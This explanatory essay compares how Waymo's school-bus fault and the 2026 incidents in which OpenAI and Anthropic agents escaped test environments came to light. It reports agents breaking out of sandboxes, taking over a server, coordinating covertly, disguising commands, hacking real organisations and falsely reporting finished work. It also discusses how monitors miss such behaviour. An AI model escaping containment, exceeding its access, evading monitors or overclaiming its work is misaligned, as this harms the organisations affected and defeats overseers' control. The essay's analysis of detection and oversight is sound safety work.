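On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its investigation with a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, which will examine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the repair, according to Claims Journal. But the fleet also drove far more miles after the repair: about 18 million between mid-September and 17 November 2025, and more than 100 million from then until the following June. If the rate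 per mile had not changed, well over four-fifths of the incidents would have come after the repair. A share of 55 per cent would therefore indicate a large improvement, while 90 per cent would indicate none. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the repair reduced the rate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

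### The rule of three

A simple piece of statistics helps to judge a clean record like that one. Suppose a failure has the same unknown chance p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

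p ≈ 3/n

Under the statisticians' rule of three, 100 trials without a failure give a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3 per cent on the failure rate. The true rate may be far lower, but if it were above that bound, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 trials would be less than 1 in 20. The same formula gives the 300 airline crews needed to confirm the FAA's figure of 1 in 100.

The rule also works for miles or weeks. There were about 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November 2026. If Waymo received no citations in that time, the upper bound is 3/20, or 0.15 citations a week, a tenth of the weekly rate of violations Austin recorded in autumn 2025. That would be good evidence that Waymo's later changes worked, at least where districts issue citations as consistently as Austin did.

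The numbers are much larger for road deaths. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars must travel without a death to show that they are no worse than the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The distance is 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover it. At the time, this seemed to rule out proving safety by driving.

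Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It was adding more than four million miles a week, so it passed RAND's figure in early July. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Nobody blames the Waymo, but Waymo's safety comparison includes crashes regardless of fault. With one fatal crash instead of none, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the upper bound is 1.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. So the mileage is not yet enough to show, from deaths alone, that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver.

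### What Waymo's safety figures compare

The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common. Waymo reports that through June 2026 its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82 per cent fewer with any reported injury, and 93 per cent fewer in which a pedestrian was hurt. The first figure means about 3 crashes instead of the expected 58. The 95 per cent upper confidence bound on a count of three is about 7.8, which is still less than a seventh of 58.

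Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that federal rules require. For human drivers, it uses police reports and mileage estimates from the same cities, covering passenger vehicles on the kinds of street its cars use and excluding freeways. It then adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because people do not report an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. That correction is uncertain, but without it the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 74 per cent lower.

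Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan said in Waymo's *From the road* (2026) that finding consistent results across locations helps support them. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts still see limits in the data, including that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has already mapped. Waymo concedes that there is no perfect comparison between human and driverless data.

### How a good average can hide a bad fault

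When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A fleet can have that record and still mishandle school buses because it encounters them rarely.

Suppose a robotaxi meets a stopped school bus 100 times per million miles, and that one illegal pass in 1,000 injures someone. Both numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot. The table adds the injuries from illegal passes to Waymo's actual rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which is assumed to be the rate without the fault, and compares the total with the human rate of 3.77.

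| Share of stopped buses the car passes illegally | Illegal passes per million miles | Injury crashes per million miles | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.670 | 82.2% |
| 1% | 1 | 0.671 | 82.2% |
| 10% | 10 | 0.680 | 82.0% |
| 100% | 100 | 0.770 | 79.6% |

A car that ignored every school bus it met would still appear to have about 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than a human driver, so no one could find the fault by monitoring the average crash rate.

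For this fault, each trial in the rule of three is an encounter with a school bus, and most miles include none. To show that a car fails in fewer than one encounter in 1,000, an operator needs 3,000 encounters without a failure. On the assumed figures, that takes 30 million miles, or 15 weeks of the whole fleet's driving in autumn 2025. Waymo began installing its repair six days after approving it. If every car in the fleet had tested the repair for those six days, the fleet would have met about 170 buses, and even with no failures the test would have ruled out only failure rates above 1.8 per cent. In the four-hour car park test, a hundred approaches without a failure would have ruled out only rates above 3 per cent, and approaches to the same few parked buses are hardly independent trials.

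Nobody outside Waymo knows how many times its robotaxis have encountered a stopped school bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for a count for each vehicle. Without those counts, the 24 violations in Austin cannot be compared with the roughly 7,000 that all drivers commit there in a year.

### Whether old miles count for new software

All these calculations treat the miles as trials of one unchanging system, but Waymo replaces its software regularly. On a strict view, each release is a new driver with no record, and none would be in use long enough for its record to show that it is safe. About 11 weeks passed between the release of 20 August and the one that fixed it, long enough for the fleet to drive some 22 million miles. If nobody had died in that distance, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 13.6 deaths per 100 million miles, 12 times the American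 average.

The opposite view is that most of the evidence from an old release still applies to a new one, because the new release keeps most of the old program. Waymo's injury rates have stayed low through several years of updates, which would be unlikely if the safety of each release were unrelated to that of the one before.

The school-bus fault suggests that past miles are better evidence for some safety claims than for others. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025. A month later, a change to the prediction software altered how they behaved around stopped buses, although the feature for priority vehicles was older. Past miles were a poor guide to that behaviour but still a fair guide to the overall injury rate, which combines thousands of different situations, because any one update is likely to worsen only a few of them. An operator can reasonably use its old miles to support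 a claim of a low average injury rate, but it needs to test a particular rare manoeuvre again after any change that could affect it. The August release shows how hard it is to know which changes those are.

### Who can see a fault in a fleet

The operator's logs should be the quickest source, since the cars record nearly everything they do. Waymo's monitoring found a case within days of the September rollout. But logs are useful only if someone has specified what to search for, and they can repeat the car's mistake. A search that relied on the remote worker's answer of 12 January, for example, would wrongly classify that bus as having its signals off.

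Engineers can repeat an encounter thousands of times in simulation before a release, which they cannot do on real roads. But simulation covers only the situations they think to include, and its results depend on how well they model other people's behaviour. Waymo validated its November repair before installing it, but its cars still passed more school buses afterwards.

Mandatory crash reports were no help with the school buses. Federal rules oblige driverless-car companies to report crashes, and a car that passes a bus without touching anything has not crashed. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, by contrast, NHTSA heard from the company the same day and received the required report five days later. A system triggered by collisions would have registered the school-bus fault only once a car had hit someone. (Laws on reporting AI incidents face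 a similar choice of threshold.)

That left outsiders with cameras to find the failures. Austin's school district had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch human drivers who passed illegally. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, software picks out possible violations, a contractor's staff filter them, and the district's police decide which deserve a citation. This process didn't depend on Waymo, but someone had to connect the cases, and the district did that only after the news from Atlanta.

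Outsiders also detect faults only where there are cameras. Austin accounts for about 8 per cent of Waymo's miles but most of the publicly counted violations. Los Angeles, where Waymo has driven three times as far, has no documented cases, according to Education Week (2026). This may be because the cars behave better there or because fewer people are checking.

Independent video matters most when a company is not candid. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise staff met regulators the next day. They played the video, or tried to over a poor connection, but did not mention the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate,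 later found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by that day. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left it out.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November the company recalled 950 cars because any of them might have tried to pull over after such a collision. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service that December. Cruise had a duty to report the crash, and there was a complete recording of it, but the recording belonged to the company. In Austin the school district had its own recordings, so it could contradict Waymo's assurance within two weeks.

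### Whether fleets learn faster than drivers

Waymo's best argument is that one correction can apply to every car in its fleet. A ticket for passing a school bus may make one driver more careful, but it has very little effect on other drivers. Austin recorded 10,000 to 12,000 illegal passes a year before it put cameras on its buses, and School Transportation News reports that the figure has since fallen to a little over 7,000. If Waymo's claim of no citations since March is right, its cars went from 1.5 violations a week in Austin to almost none in well under a year.

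However, a fleet can also lose a learned behavior in every vehicle at once, as Waymo's did in September 2025. Correcting the problem took longer than the 12-day repair suggests, since violations continued for at least four months afterwards, while the fleet kept growing.

The Austin district had asked Waymo to stop driving while school buses were running, about eight hours a day, until the problem was fixed. Waymo disagreed with the district about the risk and refused. Average injury rates gave Waymo's position some support. Its cars have driven about 300,000 miles a week in Austin since they began carrying passengers there in March 2025. If a third of those miles fell in the hours the district wanted closed, 1.5 illegal passes a week comes to 15 per million miles. Human drivers on the same streets would have about 0.17 crashes with serious injury per million miles, and Waymo's cars have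 had none. If people had driven those miles instead, the pause would have reduced serious injuries overall only if more than about one in 90 illegal passes seriously hurt someone. At that rate, Austin's human drivers would seriously injure nearly 80 people a year by passing school buses, and the district would have noticed that many injuries even without cameras.

The calculation leaves out who bears the risk, since passengers gain from the safer ride but children at the bus stop do not. It also assumes that Waymo had to choose between a full pause and none. The company could have kept its cars off streets with school-bus stops during those hours, though this would have made some trips longer, until it had enough school-bus encounters without a failure to show the repair worked.

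## AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: missed warnings and late discovery

Waymo's cars recorded nearly everything they did, but it took a school district's cameras to show how often they passed stopped buses. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had a similar problem in July 2026, when AI agents it was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had extensive records of the agents' actions, but Hugging Face announced the intrusion four days before OpenAI recognised that its own agents were probably responsible.

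The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards so the test would measure the models' full ability.

### Ten weeks of signs at OpenAI

The dates in this table come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August 2026. The "message board" was an internal server that OpenAI had set up to supply agents with software packages. Agents used it to leave one another notes.

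| Date (2026) | Sign or event | Who at OpenAI knew, and what they decided | Days until recognition on 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first note, asking for a missing file | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has reported | 69 |
| About 26 May | Agents use the message board and reach the internet without permission | An internal team saw both; OpenAI reports no decision | 55 |
| 27 June | A security tool detects scanning of the internal network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the run need not stop | 23 |
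| 4–5 July | The server fails under the agents' traffic | Responders found that agents had taken control of it, shut it down and rebuilt it | 15 |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | Leaders of the response did not know about the message board | 13 |
| 11–13 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems | Nobody | 9 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data | 4 |
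| 19 July | The security tool detects unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later | 1 |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials turn up among files the agents had stored | Responders contacted Hugging Face and recognised the connection | 0 |

The detection delay was nine days counting from the first breach on 11 July, or 69 days counting from the first note. The longer figure may overstate the delay, because staff had recognised parts of the problem well before 20 July. As at Dhahran, the length of the delay depends on whom we count as able to act.

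### Who could have stopped the tests

In May, OpenAI's monitoring of its agents did not cover every run in which they used tools, so the first notes could remain on the server unread. The team that noticed the activity around 26 May saw agents communicating and agents on the internet, both elements of the later incident. In its account, OpenAI does not name the team or say whether the team told anyone who could halt a training run.

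The on-call staff knew more on 27 June, and their advice decided whether the run continued. Their decision to let it go on is understandable, since they had found an explanation for the activity, and ExploitGym asks agents to hack things, so its security alerts look much like false alarms. But the test did not call for agents to confer or to scan OpenAI's network. OpenAI could also have stopped the evaluation and restarted it the next day. As with Knight Capital, a halt that does so little harm is worthwhile even when the chance of a real failure is low. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

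Stopping that run would not have been enough, because the agents that entered Hugging Face came from runs that started on or after 7 July. The decision to resume the tests that day mattered more. The responders to the outage had the authority to shut things down, and they used it. They also closed the security hole that the agents had exploited, a narrow repair like the one Knight made after its test-data error in 2011. On 6 July the rebuilt server blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses, which look like near misses. After the tests resumed, agents were on the internet again by 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC).

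By 5 July, teams at OpenAI had together seen almost all the important evidence. One team had seen agents using the message board and the internet, the on-call staff had traced the network scanning to the board, and the incident responders had found that agents had taken over a server. The leaders responsible for detection and response did not know that the board existed, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. OpenAI says the difficulty arose partly because the behaviour did not fit its existing categories of safety incident and security incident. It now plans to name in advance which teams must join a response and who can pause or restart the work.

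The delay also let the fault grow. The research model behind most of the intrusion was trained while the message board and the unauthorised internet access were available. OpenAI later reviewed its training records and found cases in which agents had earned rewards for probing their surroundings. Such probing became more common during one of the runs that contributed to the model. The formula that calculates harm from detection delay and intervention time is based on a constant rate of damage, so it understates the harm from those weeks.

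### What outsiders could and could not check

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, about nine a minute. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. There was so much traffic that even a crude count of unusual writes to the server would probably have shown that something was wrong.

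The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read some 1,300 very long transcripts (records of an agent's reasoning and actions). In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised some of its commands, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile without knowing which logs each refers to. This matters because any search of old records depends on their accuracy.

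OpenAI also set the period the investigators examined, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. Outsiders have therefore checked much of what the agents did, but not OpenAI's account of who at the company knew what in May and June. Congress could test that account, since the attack has prompted a Senate investigation, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*.

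Other outsiders besides Hugging Face had evidence that OpenAI lacked or had not recognised. On 4 September researchers reported that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had posted 18,000 messages on a public German wiki over six weeks, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). The wiki's administrator was deleting pages by 19 June, eight days before OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym run continue. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that OpenAI has since acknowledged the episode. In another case, an agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government statistics portal in June, and the authorities heard about it only in September. Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI also disclosed six further incidents in September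 and introduced a process for staff to report safety problems internally.

### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible. Two days later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began reviewing its own past hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Staff found suspicious transcripts on the first day and stopped all such tests. By the next day they had identified three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error had left internet access open, although Claude had been told in its instructions that it had none.

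The earliest of these runs dated from April. The evidence had lain in Anthropic's files for about three months, and staff needed about a day to find it once they looked. Nobody else was likely to tell them. Of the three affected organisations, Anthropic had reached two by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything. In one incident Claude had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 outside systems had run it. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the attack only from its own review. It began that review because OpenAI had published, so one company's disclosure exposed a latent failure at another. (This is also the main argument for sharing incident reports.)

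In August, while gathering transcripts for a separate METR investigation, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access. Its original search had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records, and the agent had overlooked this set. The runs included a fourth incident, which involved an early version of the model Claude Opus 4.6 and had occurred in January, roughly seven months before Anthropic found it.

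Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage, which took little compute, flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those in a second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

### Rare incidents and false alarms

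The four incidents took up seven runs, because one of them involved four runs against the same target. Seven in 481 million is about one transcript in 69 million. When real cases are this rare, even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. The share of its alerts that are real is

share real = p(1 − m) ÷ [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

where p is the base rate (the share of transcripts that contain a serious incident), m is the miss rate, and f is the share of harmless transcripts that set off an alert. The table applies this to Anthropic's searches. It assumes a monitor that misses nothing and tries two values of f. Both are invented, since Anthropic has not published this figure for its own reviewer.

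| Records searched | Known serious runs | False alarms at 1 in 1,000 | Share of alerts that are real | False alarms at 1 in 100,000 | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 141,006 runs in the first review | 6 | 141 | 4% | 1.4 | 81% |
| 9.2 million flagged transcripts | 7 | 9,200 | 0.08% | 92 | 7% |
| All 481 million transcripts | 7 | 481,000 | 0.0015% | 4,810 | 0.15% |

Suppose a person needs ten minutes to check each alert, which is optimistic for runs that lasted between 10 and 34 hours. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, one person would need three working days to check the false alarms from the first review, about 38 weeks for those from the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and about 40 years for those from the full set. This is why Anthropic first used a filter that needed little compute. The filter discarded 98 per cent of the transcripts, and only about one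 in 1.3 million of those it kept came from a known serious incident. Many of the rest may have had internet access for legitimate reasons, so they were false alarms only if a flag is treated as evidence of an attack.

A narrow search has a higher base rate and wastes less effort on false alarms, but it cannot find anything outside its limits, such as the January incident. The wide search covered that gap, but its base rate was about 3,000 times lower.

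It is also unclear how reassuring the result is. The wide search found all four known incidents, but a search that misses 53 per cent of incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). These four may also have been easier to find than average, since somebody had already found them. The result makes it unlikely that there are many more incidents like these, but it is weaker evidence about incidents that would look different in a transcript.

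Reviewers can improve their chances of finding trouble by starting where it is more likely. In OpenAI's testing, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. ExploitGym's creators had said that some of its tasks might be impossible, so a monitor could have given runs on the unsolved tasks priority from the start.

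People also become used to false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Faults were not rare enough to excuse these dismissals. When Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month in April, it flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of them.

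### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. Its staff had told Claude that it had no internet access, and Claude's written reasoning repeatedly described the real systems it encountered as part of a simulation. Anthropic considered this belief arguably reasonable. It was also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real.

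By the end of August, Anthropic was describing two faults in the models as well as the operational one, and in September it withdrew much of the first explanation. It now says the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, which it calls biased reasoning, and were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task, which it calls recklessness. It regrets using Claude's own statements to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

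The new explanation rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they received. Claude Mythos 5, the model that had uploaded the package, kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when they were shown single pieces of the evidence without the earlier context. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company but had treated the attack as permitted by the test. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

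In these tests, the model that had stopped in July went on attacking from most of the points where researchers restarted it, so it may have stopped by luck. Anthropic had been cautious about drawing conclusions from three incidents, but had described the pattern as consistent with newer models behaving better. Later tests give that idea some support. In a simulated version of a badly configured test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

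The change in explanation matters because it changes what would fix the problem. Closing the internet connection would have been enough if only the configuration was at fault. But if the models were partly at fault, the same failure could occur wherever a model is given an impossible task and has an open way around it. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed this failure because none had combined mixed evidence about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

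METR is now investigating all four incidents under an initial eight-week agreement. It can read transcripts from outside the incident period and interview employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. This access lets METR examine late detection more thoroughly than it could at OpenAI.

### Wider monitoring and a 30-minute rule

Neither company had monitored its tests as closely as its other uses of agents. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has not published the sample size. If it had read a random 5 per cent of the 141,006 runs, it would have had a 26 per cent chance of including at least one of the six serious ones.

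Anthropic has since added a monitor that blocks an action before it takes effect if the agent appears to be breaking out of its test or has unexpectedly reached the internet. The monitor then ends the run and alerts a person. Like a pre-trade limit in a stockbroker's system, it acts without waiting for someone to diagnose the problem. Anthropic also asks its testing partners to check the network settings before every evaluation, to confirm that each task has a solution, and to tell the model which actions are forbidden rather than say it is unable to take them.

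OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) extends monitoring to all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by reward) in which its more capable models use tools. Simple detectors continuously examine the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that need more computing power. Anthropic's search similarly used a less computationally intensive stage first. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covers. The company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened these defences.

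The new system is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it goes to the safety, security and research teams at once. They then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This rule reverses the burden of proof the FAA applied to the 737 MAX, when it wanted evidence of danger before grounding the fleet. If the monitor had given the 27 June alert top priority, the rule would probably have changed the outcome, because staff had confirmed that the activity was real. It would also have shortened the response on 19 July, when the alert came at 12:03 and responders began stopping runs at 17:37. The rule would have required them to pause the runs by 12:33. At 14:43 agents were reading 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's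 own systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

The rule will be hard to keep if false alarms are common. Suppose that OpenAI runs 50,000 agent tasks a day and that one harmless task in 10,000 triggers a top-priority alert. Staff would get five false alarms a day. At one in 1,000 they would get 50, and spending half an hour on each would take 25 hours of work a day. They would have to pause work constantly, hire several teams or start dismissing alerts quickly, as some of Anthropic's reviewers did.

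### Whether the new monitor would have given a day's warning

OpenAI says that if its new monitor had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim is credible for this incident. More than 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message on 8 July, and the first breach came on 11 July. Even a monitor that missed nine out of ten agents would have a 99.5 per cent chance of flagging at least one of 50, if its misses were independent.

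By the same arithmetic, the result may not carry over to other incidents. Three of Anthropic's four incidents each involved a single run, and a monitor that misses nine runs in ten would probably have missed each of them. Misses are also seldom fully independent, because a misleading argument that gets past a monitor once may get past it every time.

OpenAI also tested the monitor on an incident that its engineers had already studied in detail. The company acknowledges that hindsight made this kind of behaviour easier to find in old records. A fairer test would use faults that the monitor's designers had not seen, such as ones that colleagues plant in secret.

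Anthropic ran a similar test on its own incidents and published the results, including a failure. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards for signs of sabotage and extreme recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. That monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Anthropic's staff had made much the same mistake in July, when they relied on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

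An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI had two weeks' warning on 27 June and six days' warning on 5 July.

### The September escape and the autumn pause

On 20 September, another OpenAI research model found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted an external chatbot while trying to answer a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, TechSpot reports. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

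OpenAI took nine days to recognise the July intrusion, but only about 18 minutes to recognise a smaller escape in September. The September detection is better evidence for the monitor than the reconstruction of the July intrusion, because the engineers did not know the escape was coming. It is still a single success, and the record would not include any escape the monitor missed. The main weakness was now intervention, which took nearly nine-tenths of the total time.

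The automatic shutdown also had a hidden fault, which came to light when OpenAI needed it. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. It decided not to resume training the model that had escaped and planned a new run instead. Its frontier models now train without live internet access. A Chinese report on the post, 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), adds that OpenAI does not guarantee that stronger models will stay contained, so it has its own best models keep trying to break out.

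The company has also built a central system for stopping models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how the system tracks every research job that runs a model and halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system goes down, the models stop too, so researchers would notice the failure at once. Other faults could stay hidden, such as a job that does not respond to the halt command, and only deliberate tests would find them. By the formula for idle safeguards, a halting system that develops one hidden fault a year on average is out of action about 4 per cent of the time if tested monthly and 1 per cent if tested weekly.

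The 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to stop. On 27 June nobody did, and a faster switch would have made no difference.

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, sets out OpenAI's other proposal, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a *safety case*, an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges how hard it is to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power. Aviation's own record is mixed, since Boeing's formal assessment of MCAS rested on a wrong assumption about pilots. But a written case would still have been useful on 7 July, because whoever wrote it would have had to explain why agents that had just taken over a server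 would not try again, and might have asked the on-call staff what they had found on 27 June.

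## Finding errors early: outcome checks, planted faults and experiments with AI agents

Most mistakes by AI agents are less dramatic than the intrusion at Hugging Face and closer to clerical errors, such as dropping a line from a ledger or skipping a file the agent was asked to review. Often only the user could notice these errors, but the user handed over the task to save time. In 2025 and 2026, several research teams measured how often agents make such errors without reporting them. Each team had to establish what an agent had done without relying on the agent's own account, and operators can use some of their methods.

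### Damaged documents

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 language models on long editing jobs in 52 fields, from accounting to crystallography. The researchers built 310 test cases around real documents. An expert would normally have to judge each edit, so they used only edits that can be undone. A model might split a non-profit's ledger into one file per type of expense, then merge the files back in date order in a fresh session. A perfect model would return the original ledger. For each field, the researchers wrote a program that compared the content of the original and returned documents. For a recipe, the program deducted many points if 200 grams of butter became 800 grams, but none if it became 0.2 kilograms.

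After 20 edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had corrupted about a quarter of the content on average. The average for all 19 models was about half. The exception was Python code, which 17 models handled almost without loss. Giving four of the models tools for reading files and running code made the results slightly worse.

Newer models have replaced these and probably do better. But the errors were sparse and severe, which makes them hard to spot, and a short trial did not predict them. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91 per cent after two edits, but after 20 edits GPT 5 scored 48 per cent and Kimi K2.5 scored 64 per cent. The method can also miss errors that cancel out. If a model files a train ticket under "food" when it splits the ledger, merging the files may hide the mistake.

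### Reports of work that nobody did

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested whether agents read what they say they have read. The researchers ran 12 models 1,140 times in total on five review jobs, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. All the files for any one job fit in every model's context window. The researchers used recorded tool calls to determine what each agent had read, and counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to it had reached the agent.

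By that generous standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9 per cent of runs. An AI judge then compared the agents' final reports with the list of untouched files. In 52.8 per cent of the incomplete runs the agent explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 27.5 per cent it did not mention that it had left files untouched.

The researchers also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 per cent of the defects, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed even more, 76.8 per cent, but their users had been warned. The rates probably overstate the problem in everyday work, because the researchers made the jobs demanding after simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

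*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines a sample of 435 reports that coding agents wrote for software developers during real work. One researcher checked each claim against the session records, and a second verified the labels. In 37 per cent of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported.

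Agents that gave misleading reports had often done real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong repository, so the developer's request was still unfinished. Yang and colleagues also studied cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent conceded the point. Resolving such a case took a median of only 5.6 minutes of the agent's working time, but this figure excludes errors that nobody caught.

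In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) looked at 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations handled by eight families of models. A program compared the final state of the company's database with what the task required, and found 1,730 failures. Agents claimed success in 45 per cent of the failures in airline tasks and 48 per cent of those in retail tasks. One agent told a customer that a $686 refund was on its way, but the database had no record of it.

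The figure was only 3 per cent in the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. That may have discouraged false claims, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because the telecoms tasks were the only ones that allowed such a check and they produced only 15 false claims.

### Locating the faulty step

An operator who knows that a task failed still has to find out where it went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the earliest mistake in each log whose correction would have made the task succeed. The best automatic method, which used a language model to read the logs, identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent.

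Those logs were fairly short. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had people annotate 1,140 failed runs, which averaged 156 steps each and came from programming, web browsing, travel planning and other tasks. In the median run, the agents took another 48 steps after the decisive error. The best method found the exact step where that error occurred in 24.1 per cent of runs.

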